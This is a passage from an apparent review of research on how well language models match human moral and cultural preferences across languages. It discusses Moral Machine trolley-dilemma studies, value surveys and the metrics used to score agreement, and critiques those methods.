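These changes are small. GPT-5.4 started 0.34 away from the human answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and even asking it for a prediction closed only about a fifth of that gap. But the wording still determines the conclusion, because GPT-5.4 would appear to adapt to the country in a study that only asked for predictions but not in one that only changed the language.

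The prompts also partly overlapped, because all of them, including the request for a prediction, included an instruction to choose the option that best matched the model's own view if it was unsure. Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction prompts, and its score leaves out the rest.

Asking a model to answer as a native speaker isn't equivalent to having it use the language either. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, gave eight models 600 requests for advice about relationships, family and work. In one condition, the models received and answered the requests in another language, such as Korean. In the other, they answered in English as a native speaker of that language. The personas recommended confrontation more often, and softer courses such as mediation or compromise less often. Won and Hu had no human answers for comparison, so their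 study can't show which method comes closer to the advice native speakers would give.

Naming a country can also make a model overshoot. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked one model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. With no country named, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, the figure rose to 73.9%. About 31% of Russians chose that option, so the model's first answer was closer to theirs. Across all the questions, though, naming Russia made the model's answers most similar to those of Russians.

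A model's estimate of how a group would answer can differ from the answers it writes as imagined members of that group. Meister and colleagues measured the error as *total variation distance*, the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. GPT-4's error was 0.229 when it stated percentages and 0.278 when it wrote out 30 answers. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a collection of behavioral-science tests, found a similar gap for most general-purpose models. Models built to simulate behavior tended to show the opposite pattern. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating people's answers and last at describing them.

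Only prompts that ask for the model's own choice and name no country test the effect of language alone. If a Swahili prompt also names Kenya, the answer may draw on English text about Kenyans. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) tested ten models in 11 languages and found that naming a culture improved agreement more than switching to its language. Doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. So if a model matches Kenyans' answers when told to answer as a Kenyan, that is weak evidence that it has learned anything from Swahili text.

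A model's own choices may not match its estimates for any country. Eriksson and colleagues also had their four models rate the scenarios with no society named. Three models' ratings were closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth's were second closest. But when the researchers compared the same ratings with the real survey results, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest out of 90.

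### Distance over six preferences

Jin and colleagues describe people and models by the same six numbers, one for each of the Moral Machine's trade-offs: how often they spare humans, women, the fit, people of high status, the young and the larger group. If the human figures are *h*₁ to *h*₆ and the model's are *m*₁ to *m*₆, the *misalignment score* is the straight-line distance between them:

√[(*h*₁ − *m*₁)² + (*h*₂ − *m*₂)² + … + (*h*₆ − *m*₆)²]

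A score of 0 is a perfect match. Each figure lies between 0 and 1, so the maximum is √6 ≈ 2.45.

The table below compares one human group with three models. All the preferences in it are invented.

| | Species | Gender | Fitness | Status | Age | Number | Distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.75 | | |
| Coin-flipping model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | undefined |
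| Always takes the majority side | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | undefined |
| Human order, exaggerated | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.99 |

For the coin-flipping model, the differences are 0.30, 0.06, 0.08, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.25. Their squares add up to 0.246, and the square root of that is 0.50.

Distance can favor indecisive models. The model that always takes the majority side does much worse than the coin-flipper, at 0.81, although it gives the most common human answer every time. The coin-flipper is better for reproducing the range of human answers, but probably worse for giving a single piece of advice, because on average 68% of people would agree with the majority-side model's choice and only 50% with the coin-flipper's.

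Jin and colleagues present each pair of victims in both orders so that a habit of choosing the first or second option doesn't look like a moral preference. As a result, a model that always chose the first option would get 0.50 on all six preferences and the same score as the coin-flipper, even though its choices weren't random.

Comparing scores with the maximum of 2.45 also makes them look better than they are. A model could be that far from a human group only if the group always chose one side of every trade-off and the model always chose the other. A model that always took the minority side would be only 1.68 away from the people in the table. Choosing by coin flip would score 0.50 against them, about a fifth of the maximum.

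### Correlation and exaggeration

*Pearson correlation* measures whether two sets of figures rise and fall together. If *h̄* and *m̄* are the average human and model figures, and Σ means adding up over the preferences, it is

*r* = Σ(*hᵢ* − *h̄*)(*mᵢ* − *m̄*) / √[Σ(*hᵢ* − *h̄*)² × Σ(*mᵢ* − *m̄*)²]

The result lies between −1 and 1. *Spearman correlation* applies the same formula to ranks, so it depends only on the order of the figures.

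The exaggerating model's Pearson and Spearman correlations with the humans both round to 0.99. It ranks the trade-offs almost exactly as people do, but it spares the young 95% of the time, compared with 74% for people. Correlation doesn't reflect this gap because multiplying all of a model's figures by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves *r* unchanged. The correlation is undefined for the coin-flipper and the majority-side model because their figures never vary, so the formula divides by zero.

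With only six preferences, a high correlation can easily be due to chance. Unrelated figures correlate above 0.8 or below −0.8 about one time in twenty. The correlation also depends on how researchers label the trade-offs. If they record how often each respondent spares men, instead of how often each spares women, the human figure for gender becomes 0.44 and the majority-side model's becomes 0. The model's correlation then goes from undefined to about 0.8, even though the answers and the distance are unchanged.

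A correlation over six preferences within one language can show whether a model ranks trade-offs as the speakers do, while a correlation over many languages for a single preference can show whether the model's answers vary across languages as people's do. A model that gives identical answers in every language could do very well on the first measure, but the second would be undefined.

Eriksson and colleagues used the cross-population kind of correlation. For each scenario, they correlated the models' estimates with the survey averages across societies, and the mean correlations were only 0.23 to 0.33. They measured the size of the differences separately, and found that the models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the survey averages did. So the models often got the pattern of differences wrong and made societies look too similar. Within a society, though, the models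 spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did.

### One answer where people give many

A setting called *temperature* affects how a program picks the next word from a model's probabilities. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable word, so a model that gives "the boy" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% will both answer "the boy" every time.

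Studies set the model's temperature anywhere from 0 to 1, with 0.7 a common compromise, according to Czolgowski and Iyasele. Jin and colleagues used 0, so their percentages come from counting a model's answers across different dilemmas, not from repeating the same one. Suppose a model always spares the younger person in the same three of four dilemmas, while people split 75 to 25 in favor of the younger person on each of the four. Both have an age preference of 0.75, so they match perfectly on age, even though the model gives the same answer every time it sees a given dilemma and people disagree on all four.

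Libovický found that the method of drawing answers from a model can reverse a conclusion. He asked a small model from the French company Mistral to reason before answering WVS questions, and measured the average squared difference from American answers. The difference was 0.188 when the model always took the most probable word and 0.022 when he sampled many answers. By the same measure, Americans and Britons differ by 0.009, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069. The same model could therefore seem almost as close to Americans as another Western country is, or much further from them than Germans are from Iranians. The estimates took about 100 samples to settle, and most of the earlier studies he lists used between one and ten.

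To compare whole distributions of answers, Durmus and colleagues use *Jensen–Shannon distance*. The formula, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) give it in *CultureBank*, starts by averaging the human distribution *P* and the model's distribution *Q* to get a midpoint *M*. It then measures how far each lies from that midpoint:

*M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)

distance = √[½*D*(*P*, *M*) + ½*D*(*Q*, *M*)], where *D*(*P*, *M*) = Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ* / *mᵢ*)

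With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Durmus and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get a similarity score, then average the scores over questions.

Suppose 75% of people would save the boy. A model that always saves him has a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.37 from their answers, while a model that flips a coin has a distance of 0.22. Both models have a total variation distance of 0.25. Whether the decisive model scores worse than the coin-flipping one therefore depends on which of these two reasonable measures is used. Libovický found the same problem in real data. Average squared difference and *D*, which researchers often use alone and call Kullback–Leibler divergence, correlated at only 0.47 across his tests.

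Jensen–Shannon distance also treats answers as unordered categories. If everyone in a country strongly agrees with a statement, a model that always answers "agree" and one that always answers "strongly disagree" are both at distance 1. For ordered answers, Wedgwood and colleagues prefer *Wasserstein distance*, as do Czolgowski and Iyasele. It counts how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move to match. On a four-point scale with the maximum distance set to 1, the model that answers "agree" is at distance 1/3 and the one that answers "strongly disagree" is at distance 1.

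A model that always gives the same answer can still match people closely when they are nearly unanimous. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 1,618 real-life dilemmas and found that models reproduced human judgments only where most people agreed. Post-training may contribute to this pattern. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which combines 20 datasets of human answers, found that instruction tuning helped models predict answers to questions on which people agreed but made their predictions worse on questions that divided people.

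A model may match the distribution of people's answers to every question and still not resemble a population, because people's answers to different questions are related. Someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society, for example, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how far the links between answers in repeated model runs differed from those in the human sample. For the Mistral model with sampling, the version that came so close to American averages, answers were more strongly linked than people's, and the difference was 1.62. Between human populations, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

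### What a coin would score, and what people would

A score means little without knowing what a model could get by guessing. In a study by Meister and colleagues, spreading the answers evenly over all the options produced an error of 0.363. GPT-4 did better (0.229) when it stated percentages, but worse (0.550) when the researchers read the probabilities directly from the model. Always choosing the most common human answer produced an error of about 0.71, yet it would get a perfect score in a study that counted only whether the model picked the majority answer.

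Hu and colleagues build the random baseline into their score. In its basic form, it is

100 × (1 − model's distance from people / even guess's distance from people)

On this scale, 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing evenly among the answers. The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten scored below 0. The misalignment score has no such correction for guessing. The best of Jin and colleagues' 19 models scored 0.55, which is hard to interpret without knowing what coin flips would score against the same people's answers.

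When researchers compare languages, they need a separate baseline for each one. A model that picks every answer by coin flip is 0.12 away from speakers who split 55 to 45 on all six trade-offs, but 0.98 away from speakers who split 90 to 10. It would seem to agree eight times better with the more divided speakers, even though it had learned nothing. A ranking of languages by raw distance may therefore partly reflect how divided their speakers are, which could hide an effect of training data or be mistaken for one.

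The model's answers in English are a better baseline for measuring the effect of language itself. If its Swahili answers are no closer to Swahili speakers' answers than its English ones are, using Swahili hasn't improved agreement, however good the score. Wedgwood and colleagues use this baseline in their table, and only Gemini improved when they changed the language alone.

A distance of exactly 0 is unrealistic because the human figures come from a limited sample. One way to estimate the *ceiling*, the best agreement a study could reasonably expect, is to split the respondents at random into two halves and measure the distance between them. With the invented human preferences above, the halves would typically be about 0.16 apart with 200 choices per trade-off and about 0.02 apart with 10,000.

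The split is a slightly harsh test, because each half contains its own chance error. A model that knew the preferences of the whole population would differ from the full sample of 200 choices by about 0.08. Still, a score of 0.15 could be close to the best possible in a country with few respondents but clearly imperfect in one with many. If speakers of low-resource languages have smaller samples, chance error alone will make agreement with them look worse.

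Noise also lowers correlations. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for it, the average correlations between models and surveys rose only from 0.23–0.33 to 0.26–0.40, so sampling error can't explain most of the mismatch. Scores for a model's imagined respondents need a similar allowance for noise, because they are based on a limited number of answers. Meister and colleagues calculated that even 30 answers drawn from the true human distribution would have an average error of 0.115.

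When a model is asked to estimate how people will answer, its accuracy should also be compared with how well people can predict one another's answers. Meister and colleagues had crowd workers estimate the answers of American groups, but didn't do this for questions that compare countries, because it would require people who know each country deeply. This kind of human ceiling is therefore hardest to measure in multilingual studies, even though they need it.

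### Averaging over languages

Jin and colleagues reduce each model's results to one number by weighting its score in every language by the number of speakers. The choice of weights can change which model comes out ahead, as these invented scores show:

| | Chinese | Swahili | Icelandic | Simple average | Weighted by speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of speakers | 80% | 19% | 1% | | |
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
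| Model B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Lower scores are better, so Model B does better on the simple average and Model A on the weighted one. The simple average measures how well a model does in the typical language, and weighting by speakers changes this to how well it matches the typical person. The difference is large with 107 languages, because Icelandic counts as much as Chinese in a simple average but hardly at all in a weighted one. Only the separate scores for each language can show whether low-resource languages fare worse, and they clearly show Model A's weakness in Swahili and Icelandic.

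In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Gao and colleagues (2025) ask models to answer for a given country in several languages and report the average across all of them, alongside results in the country's main language. The average suits their purpose because they want to know what a model associates with the country regardless of language, but it removes the differences between languages that a study of language effects needs to measure.

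The score also depends on whether researchers average across languages before or after comparing the model with people. Suppose a model spares the younger person 90% of the time in one language and 50% in another, while speakers of both do so 70% of the time. If researchers average the model's answers first, they get 70% and a perfect match, but if they score each language first, the model is 20 points off in both.

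## Dilemma experiments in many languages

The largest test on moral dilemmas is the multilingual trolley study, whose two versions reach different conclusions about low-resource languages. The first version, *Multilingual Trolley Problems for Language Models* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, July 2024), tested only GPT models and reported better agreement in English, Korean, Hungarian and Chinese than in Hindi and Somali. The final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, covers 19 models and reports no general disadvantage for any group of languages.

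### How the dilemmas work

The final version contains 460 dilemmas. Each appears in 107 languages and with the two options in both orders, which makes 98,440 questions for each model. Every dilemma tests one of the six trade-offs and holds the other five equal. A dilemma about gender might set two female doctors against two male doctors, while one about species sets people against an equal number of pets.

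The original website described the car as either continuing ahead or swerving. Jin and colleagues found that models tended to choose swerving whatever the outcome, so they removed the maneuver and stated only who would die.

Online workers rated the machine translations in 44 languages from 1 (no meaning conveyed) to 5 (all meaning conveyed). In 39 languages the average was at least 3, the rating for a substantial amount of meaning conveyed. This is a weak check because 11 languages had only one rater, including Polish, which scored 2.26, and Amharic, which scored 2.00. The ratings are also noisy, because English scored only 4.53 even though it needed no translation.

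The languages are those that Google Translate offered. They include Latin, Esperanto, and Hebrew, which is listed twice under different codes. It is hard to say which people's answers a model's Latin answers should match.

### Nineteen models and a coin

Of the 19 models, only three had a misalignment score below 0.6, and all three were from Meta's Llama family. All 19 date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date, but it shows how the score behaves.

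| | Misalignment score | Same choice when the options swap places |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 95.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 94.1% |
| GPT-3 | 0.64 | 87.1% |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 98.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.17 | 99.2% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 1.20 | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.45 | 99.5% |

Random choices would have been closer to human preferences than any of these models' choices were. The first version of the study lists the human averages: people spared humans over pets 79.1% of the time, the larger group 75.4%, the young 74.5%, people of high status 67.3%, the fit 58.1% and women 55.8%. A model that chose at random would be 0.50 away from those figures. This baseline is approximate because the published scores are averages over many languages, and people's preferences differ somewhat between them. Still, a score of 0.55 is no evidence that a model has learned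 what the speakers of a language prefer.

GPT-4o mini did worst partly because it answered nearly all-or-nothing, taking the same side of a trade-off almost every time. A model that always took the majority side would also be all-or-nothing, but it would score only about 0.80 against the human averages. To reach GPT-4o mini's 1.45, an all-or-nothing model would have to take the minority side on at least three of the six trade-offs.

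Models that chose most consistently when the order of the options was swapped tended to score poorly. The four most consistent models all scored above 1.0, while GPT-3, the least consistent, ranked fourth. This fits the measure's tendency to give indecisive models better scores.

Gender, age and fitness accounted for most of the differences between models. The Llama models, for example, spared women between 72% and 91% of the time, on average across languages, compared with 56% for people. Their preference for the young ranged from 48% to 77%.

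The table below gives the percentage of the time that people and models spared each group, and how far each model's averages were from the human averages.

| | Humans | Young | Fit | Women | High status | Larger group | Distance between averages | Misalignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79 | 75 | 58 | 56 | 67 | 75 | | |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87 | 76 | 70 | 85 | 66 | 80 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
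| Llama 3 70B | 94 | 77 | 69 | 91 | 71 | 83 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88 | 52 | 68 | 84 | 70 | 74 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 64 | 69 | 72 | 64 | 78 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

Averaged over languages, the answers of all four models are closer to people's than random answers would be. Llama 3.1 8B is the closest, yet it has by far the worst misalignment score of the four, most likely because its errors go in different directions in different languages and cancel out in the average. The models therefore seem to have learned broadly human priorities, but they do not apply them reliably in each language.

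The first version's English results support this reading. GPT-3.5 was 0.37 away from the human averages, clearly better than chance. GPT-3 Davinci, a pretrained model with no instruction tuning, was only 0.16 away, while text-davinci-003, a tuned model from the same family, was 0.70 away. That difference would fit the idea that post-training makes a model's answers less like those of the people whose text it learned from. However, Davinci's percentages may rest on few usable replies, since Jin and colleagues dropped the untuned models from their main results because many of them repeated the question instead of answering it. Two smaller untuned models were also about 0.6 away.

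### Variation that doesn't follow the speakers

Every model's preferences changed with the language. Jin and colleagues' index of language sensitivity, which is higher when preferences vary more between languages, ranged from 14.7 for Phi-3.5 MoE to 24.7 for Gemma 2 9B. More sensitive models tended to agree less with people (a correlation of 0.43 between sensitivity and misalignment), whereas they should agree more if the variation came from adapting to each language's speakers. With only 19 models, however, this correlation could be due to chance.

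The languages also don't fall into groups that make cultural sense. When Jin and colleagues grouped them by Llama 3.1 70B's preferences, Dutch fell in with Hausa, Hawaiian and Tamil, German with Swahili and Samoan, and English with Arabic, Hindi and Korean. GPT-4's preferences produced different groups, one of which consisted of Spanish, Cebuano, Latin and Tajik, without Portuguese.

Some of the variation is probably error. Asked in German whether the car should save a boy or an elderly man, text-davinci-003 replied that the boy had more time to learn, work and contribute to society, and that the car should therefore save the elderly man. In Chinese, the same model chose the elderly man for his experience and knowledge, and in Swahili it chose the boy. The scoring counts the German and Chinese answers as the same preference for the old, even though the German choice contradicts the reasoning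 given for it.

Jin and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4's explanations in each language. Nearly all made sense in most languages, but some did not in Zulu, Maori and several Slavic languages. One Zulu reply about a doctor and a homeless person repeated a meaningless sentence about testing them "as a rule". Low agreement in such a language may show that the model can't follow the question rather than that it has the wrong values.

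*One Model, Many Morals* tested other kinds of dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and found a similar pattern. Models' judgments differed between languages, but their reasoning varied much less. Utilitarian arguments, which weigh total good or harm, dominated in five of the six languages. The values that models associated with each language matched those of its speakers in only a few cases, and inconsistently.

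### Why the two versions disagree

Jin and colleagues changed the models, the measure and the test between the two versions, and cut the set of dilemmas from about 1,000 to 460.

The new models can't be the main reason the conclusion changed. Both versions include the same June 2023 release of GPT-4. In the final version, its scores, like those of the other 18 models, are unrelated to how many people speak a language.

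The two versions also measure misalignment differently, which matters more. The first version's ranking comes from a world map of GPT-4's misalignment, in which each country's color is an average over the languages spoken there. India's color therefore mixes Hindi with English, so it is a poor basis for claims about Hindi. The final version's main analysis scores each language separately.

The first version also did not test the pattern statistically. It used a map to identify the languages that stood out at each end. With more than 100 languages, some will stand out by chance, and it is easy to invent an explanation for them afterwards. The final version replaced this with a correlation across all the languages.

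The final version is the better study, but its null result doesn't refute the claim about the quantity of training data, because its correlation uses the number of speakers. The first version's list didn't follow the number of speakers either. Hungarian, one of the good languages, has far fewer speakers than Hindi, one of the bad ones, but Hindi has little text online for its size. GPT-4 could therefore have agreed less well with speakers of languages that have little text, as the first version suggests, even if its agreement was unrelated to the number of speakers.

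### A smaller experiment closer to the original

Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, covered fewer languages but stayed closer to what human visitors to the Moral Machine website saw. They used the website's own code to generate 500 sessions of 13 dilemmas (6,500 in all). For the wording, they used the website's translations into its ten languages. Each session was one continuous conversation, in which the model had to answer every dilemma with a "1" or a "2".

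Vida and colleagues tested 12 models from five families (Falcon, Gemini, Llama, GPT and MPT). They left out five that gave too few usable answers and scored the other seven on nine preferences: the six in Jin and colleagues' study, plus sparing pedestrians over passengers, sparing people who cross legally over those who don't, and staying on course over swerving.

Their scale differs from Jin and colleagues'. They record a preference as the gap between the two sides, so someone who spares the young 75% of the time and the old 25% has an age preference of 0.50, and someone with no preference has 0. The error is the root mean square of the differences between the model's nine preferences and the human ones:

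error = √[Σ(*mᵢ* − *hᵢ*)² / 9]

| | Error | Average strength of preference |
|---|---|---|
| People | | 0.27 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.299 | 0.15 |
| MPT 30B | 0.319 | 0.0 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.328 | 0.0 |
| MPT 7B | 0.336 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.367 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.394 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.672 | 0.26 |

MPT and Falcon answered at random, yet came closer to people's answers than every other model except Gemini. Vida and colleagues warn against reading the two models' low errors as moral similarity. Gemini, the best model, did slightly better than random answering. In the trolley study, too, the best model did about as well as random answering.

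Vida and colleagues also grouped the ten languages into the Moral Machine's three clusters. All four models that had real preferences did better in the Eastern cluster (Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean) than in the Western one (English, French, German, Portuguese and Russian). Gemini's error was 0.263 in the Eastern languages and 0.318 in the Western ones. Part of the gap arises because people's preferences are a little milder in the Eastern cluster, so even Falcon's random answers came closer there (0.314 against 0.335). The rest is harder to explain. The results don't support the idea that these models fit Western speakers best, which might be expected if they mainly reflected English-language text.

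None of the models reproduced the clusters of countries in the human data. Vida and colleagues had expected each model's answers in a language to resemble those of its speakers, because the model had learned from their text. They called the lack of resemblance the most surprising result.

### Two verdicts on Llama 3

Llama 3 70B ranked second out of 19 models in Jin and colleagues' trolley study and last in Vida and colleagues' experiment. The two studies also found opposite preferences. Jin and colleagues found that the model spared the larger group 83% of the time and humans over pets 94% of the time. Vida and colleagues found that it preferred to save fewer characters over more, and pets over humans, in every cluster of languages.

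Jin and colleagues asked whom the car should *save*, whereas Vida and colleagues told the model that it was a self-driving car, described two possible crashes and instructed it, "You must choose one of the two scenarios." In their example, the choice is between running over a dog and running over an old man, two executives, a boy and a cat. Llama 3 answered "2", which is scored as running over the larger group to save the dog. If "2" instead referred to the group to save, the same answer would express the opposite preference.

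The size of the error fits this explanation. A random answerer's preferences are all 0, so its error depends only on how strong people's preferences are, and comes to about 0.33. A model whose preferences were exactly the reverse of people's would have twice that error, about 0.66. Llama 3 70B's error was 0.672. It also reversed people's preferences for high status and for pedestrians.

The reversal isn't complete. Llama 3 70B had little preference about age, while people have a strong one, and in some languages it slightly favored people who crossed legally, as people do. A misreading would have reversed that preference too. Vida and colleagues didn't test other wordings of their instruction, but they suspect that wording explains a similar conflict between results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which spared fewer characters in their experiment but more in an earlier English-only test that asked which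 case was better.

The form of the answer may also contribute. Jin and colleagues had the model complete a sentence, while Vida and colleagues asked for a single digit. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used the trolley dataset but measured only each model's probabilities for the letters A and B. Of the seven models tested, Llama 3.3 70B, a later model in the family, gave answers furthest from people's. Even after an adjustment designed to bring its answers closer, it spared the larger group less often than people did in all 20 countries tested. Yet Llama 3.1 70B had spared the larger group 80% of the time when it completed a sentence.

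Running one Llama model with both prompts would settle much of this. Until then, the claim that Llama 3 prefers to run over more people is weak, because the model could produce the same data by misunderstanding the instruction. The good score in the trolley study should also be read with some caution, since it depends on a particular way of asking the question.

### Models trained mainly on Russian

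Most of these models were trained mainly on English, so the effect of the training language is hard to separate from other factors. In the ITMO University conference poster *Language-dependent Moral Basis of Large Language Models in a Trolley Dilemma*, Baltsat, Kapitonov and Popov compared two models trained mainly on Russian, YaGPT and Gigachat, with Microsoft's Phi-3.1, trained mainly on English. They gave all three models Moral Machine dilemmas in both languages.

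YaGPT's answers to Russian prompts had a correlation of 0.67 with the human data, while Phi-3.1's answers to English prompts had a correlation of 0.18. Baltsat and colleagues take this as a sign that the language of the training corpus strongly influences moral choices. The comparison can't show that, because it changes the model and the prompt language at the same time. Each model was also prompted in its main training language, so under the simplest version of the claim, both should have correlated well with the human data. The poster doesn't report YaGPT's correlation in English or Phi-3.1's in Russian, which would help separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt language.

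The correlation is also uncertain. If it covers the Moral Machine's nine preferences, unrelated figures would produce a correlation of at least 0.67, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. Whatever their main language, the models also favored intervening and often saved people of higher status, whereas human respondents leaned toward saving the young and not intervening.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

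The most recent multilingual scores come from Dao-Sy and colleagues, who tested seven openly available models, including some released in 2025 and 2026, on 310 dilemmas for each of 20 countries, in the country's own language. Unadjusted misalignment scores ranged from 0.40 for Magistral Small, a 2025 model from Mistral, to 0.85 for Llama 3.3 70B. Four of the seven models scored below the 0.50 expected from a coin flip, though Google's small Gemma 4 model was only just below it, at 0.495.

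Part of the apparent improvement over the 2024 models comes from a difference in scoring. Jin and colleagues counted the models' choices, whereas Dao-Sy and colleagues averaged the probabilities. If a model always assigns a 60% probability to choosing the larger group, counting produces a score of 100% and averaging produces 60%, which is closer to people's 75%. Phi-3.5 Mini, which was tested in both studies, scored 0.94 in one and 0.64 in the other.

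Dao-Sy and colleagues mainly wanted to improve agreement without retraining. For each country, they had the model answer as four characters based on WVS data and combined the results, which lowered the misalignment score by between 3% and 24%. Very little of this improvement came from knowledge of the country, since the scores worsened by no more than about 0.02 when they gave two Qwen models the characters of a random country or of the most distant one. They acknowledge that softening a model's answers would achieve part of the gain, so a better misalignment score can come from a change unrelated to culture.

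Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested far more models but didn't compare languages. He put up to 10,000 dilemmas to 75 model configurations, most of them released in 2024 and 2025, and measured their distance *D* from the worldwide human averages on nine preferences. Distance fell slowly as the number of parameters *S*, a measure of a model's size, went up:

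*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10)

A model ten times larger was about 21% closer to people's answers, and size explained about half of the variation in closeness. Models that reason at length before answering were closer still, especially the small ones. Release date made no difference once size was taken into account.

In the trolley study, by contrast, larger models in some families scored worse than smaller ones. Qwen 2 72B scored much worse than Qwen 2 7B, and Gemma 2 27B worse than Gemma 2 2B. Takemoto's sample is much larger and more recent, so his result is the better guide to the overall trend. But he notes that the human averages he used come mostly from Western participants, so his study can't show whether larger models also get closer to the answers of Swahili or Hindi speakers.

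### The answers that are missing

Many models refuse to choose who should die, so these results cover only the models that answered. The first version of Jin and colleagues' paper left out Claude because it declined every question about human lives. All three Llama 2 models refused throughout Vida and colleagues' experiment, although Jin and colleagues obtained scores for them. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) also reports frequent refusals. A ranking of models by agreement therefore omits some of the most cautious ones, and whether a model is included can depend on the study.

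Among the seven models that Vida and colleagues kept, 38% of sessions failed in Arabic and 30% in Korean, but only 1% in English. Most of the Arabic failures came from the weak MPT and Falcon models, often because they couldn't follow the instruction. Among the stronger models, Llama 3 70B produced no usable sessions in Portuguese, and Llama 3 8B produced none in Spanish. Spanish was the only language in the Southern cluster, so Llama 3 8B's result for that cluster has very little support.

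Newer models will often hand the decision to someone else if they can. *Act or Escalate* (2026) gave six models Moral Machine dilemmas with the option of escalating them instead of deciding. Qwen3.5-9B escalated about 70% of the time, Llama 4 Maverick between 84% and 95%, and Llama 3.3 70B almost always. Content filters kept two small GPT-5 models out of the test. A forced choice between two groups of victims therefore measures something that models like these would rarely do if they had an alternative. Bigman and Gray raised much the same objection about the human answers.

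## Moral questionnaires and value surveys in many languages

In moral questionnaires and value surveys, people and models rate statements on a scale rather than having to choose between victims, as they do in trolley dilemmas. The subjects range from chastity to tax fraud. To compare populations, some researchers change the language of the questions, some name a country in the prompt, and some do both.

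### Changing only the language

Aksoy's claim about training data comes from a language-only study of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo. Each model completed the MFQ-2 100 times in Arabic, Chinese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, rating every statement from 1 to 5. To discourage refusals, Aksoy instructed the models not to use words such as "cannot" and "unfortunately". For comparison, Aksoy randomly sampled 100 people per language from Atari and colleagues' data, leaving out Chinese and Farsi, which had too few answers.

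The two GPT models came closest to people overall. GPT-3.5 Turbo's averages did not differ significantly from people's on proportionality or loyalty, and GPT-4o mini's did not on loyalty or authority. Llama's averages differed significantly on every value except care, and Mistral NeMo's differed on all six. But the GPT models matched people poorly on care, where GPT-4o mini's difference from people was statistically the clearest of the study's 24 comparisons.

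These tests combine the six languages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Aksoy also plotted each language separately. In English, the four models gave similar scores, fairly close to the human ones. They were furthest from the human scores in Arabic and Japanese, where they also disagreed more with one another.

Aksoy writes that the GPT models' better results "may be attributed" to large and diverse training data, and that the stable English results could reflect the dominance of English in that data. The study did not measure any model's training data, so both explanations are inferences from the scores.

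The quantity of training text doesn't easily explain why the models did worse in Japanese than in French or Spanish, because Japanese is also one of the most common languages on the web. Aksoy suggests that the training data may not fully represent the language's structure and cultural context. Another possible factor is that Japanese respondents often avoid the ends of rating scales. A model that missed this habit would get their answers wrong without necessarily misjudging their values.

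Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, also changed only the language, but compared GPT-4o mini with national samples from the WVS and the European Values Study. They used 13 questions about whether actions such as divorce or taking a bribe are justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The model answered each question ten times in every survey language, with no country named. For countries surveyed in several languages, they weighted the model's answers by each language's share of the interviews. Nigeria's weights are about 55% English, 28% Hausa, 14% Yoruba and 3% Igbo.

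The model's answers varied considerably between languages, but this variation did not match the differences between countries. Agreement was highest in English-speaking and Western European countries. Elsewhere, correlations were lower and the average gap was larger.

The errors depended on the subject:

- **Cheating and bribery.** The model condemned false benefit claims, fare dodging, tax fraud and bribery almost equally in every language, and more harshly than people did.
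- **Personal life.** On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers varied much less than people's and stayed near those typical of Western countries.
- **Political violence.** People in nearly all countries reject it, but the model was more accepting, and its answers differed more between languages than people's did between countries.

The paper contradicts itself about the direction of some errors. One passage describes the model as stricter than people outside the West on the questions about personal life. But people in Western countries are more accepting of these behaviors, so a model that stays near their answers should be more permissive than people elsewhere. A more permissive model also fits better with the paper's main finding that the model made Western and non-Western countries seem more similar than they are.

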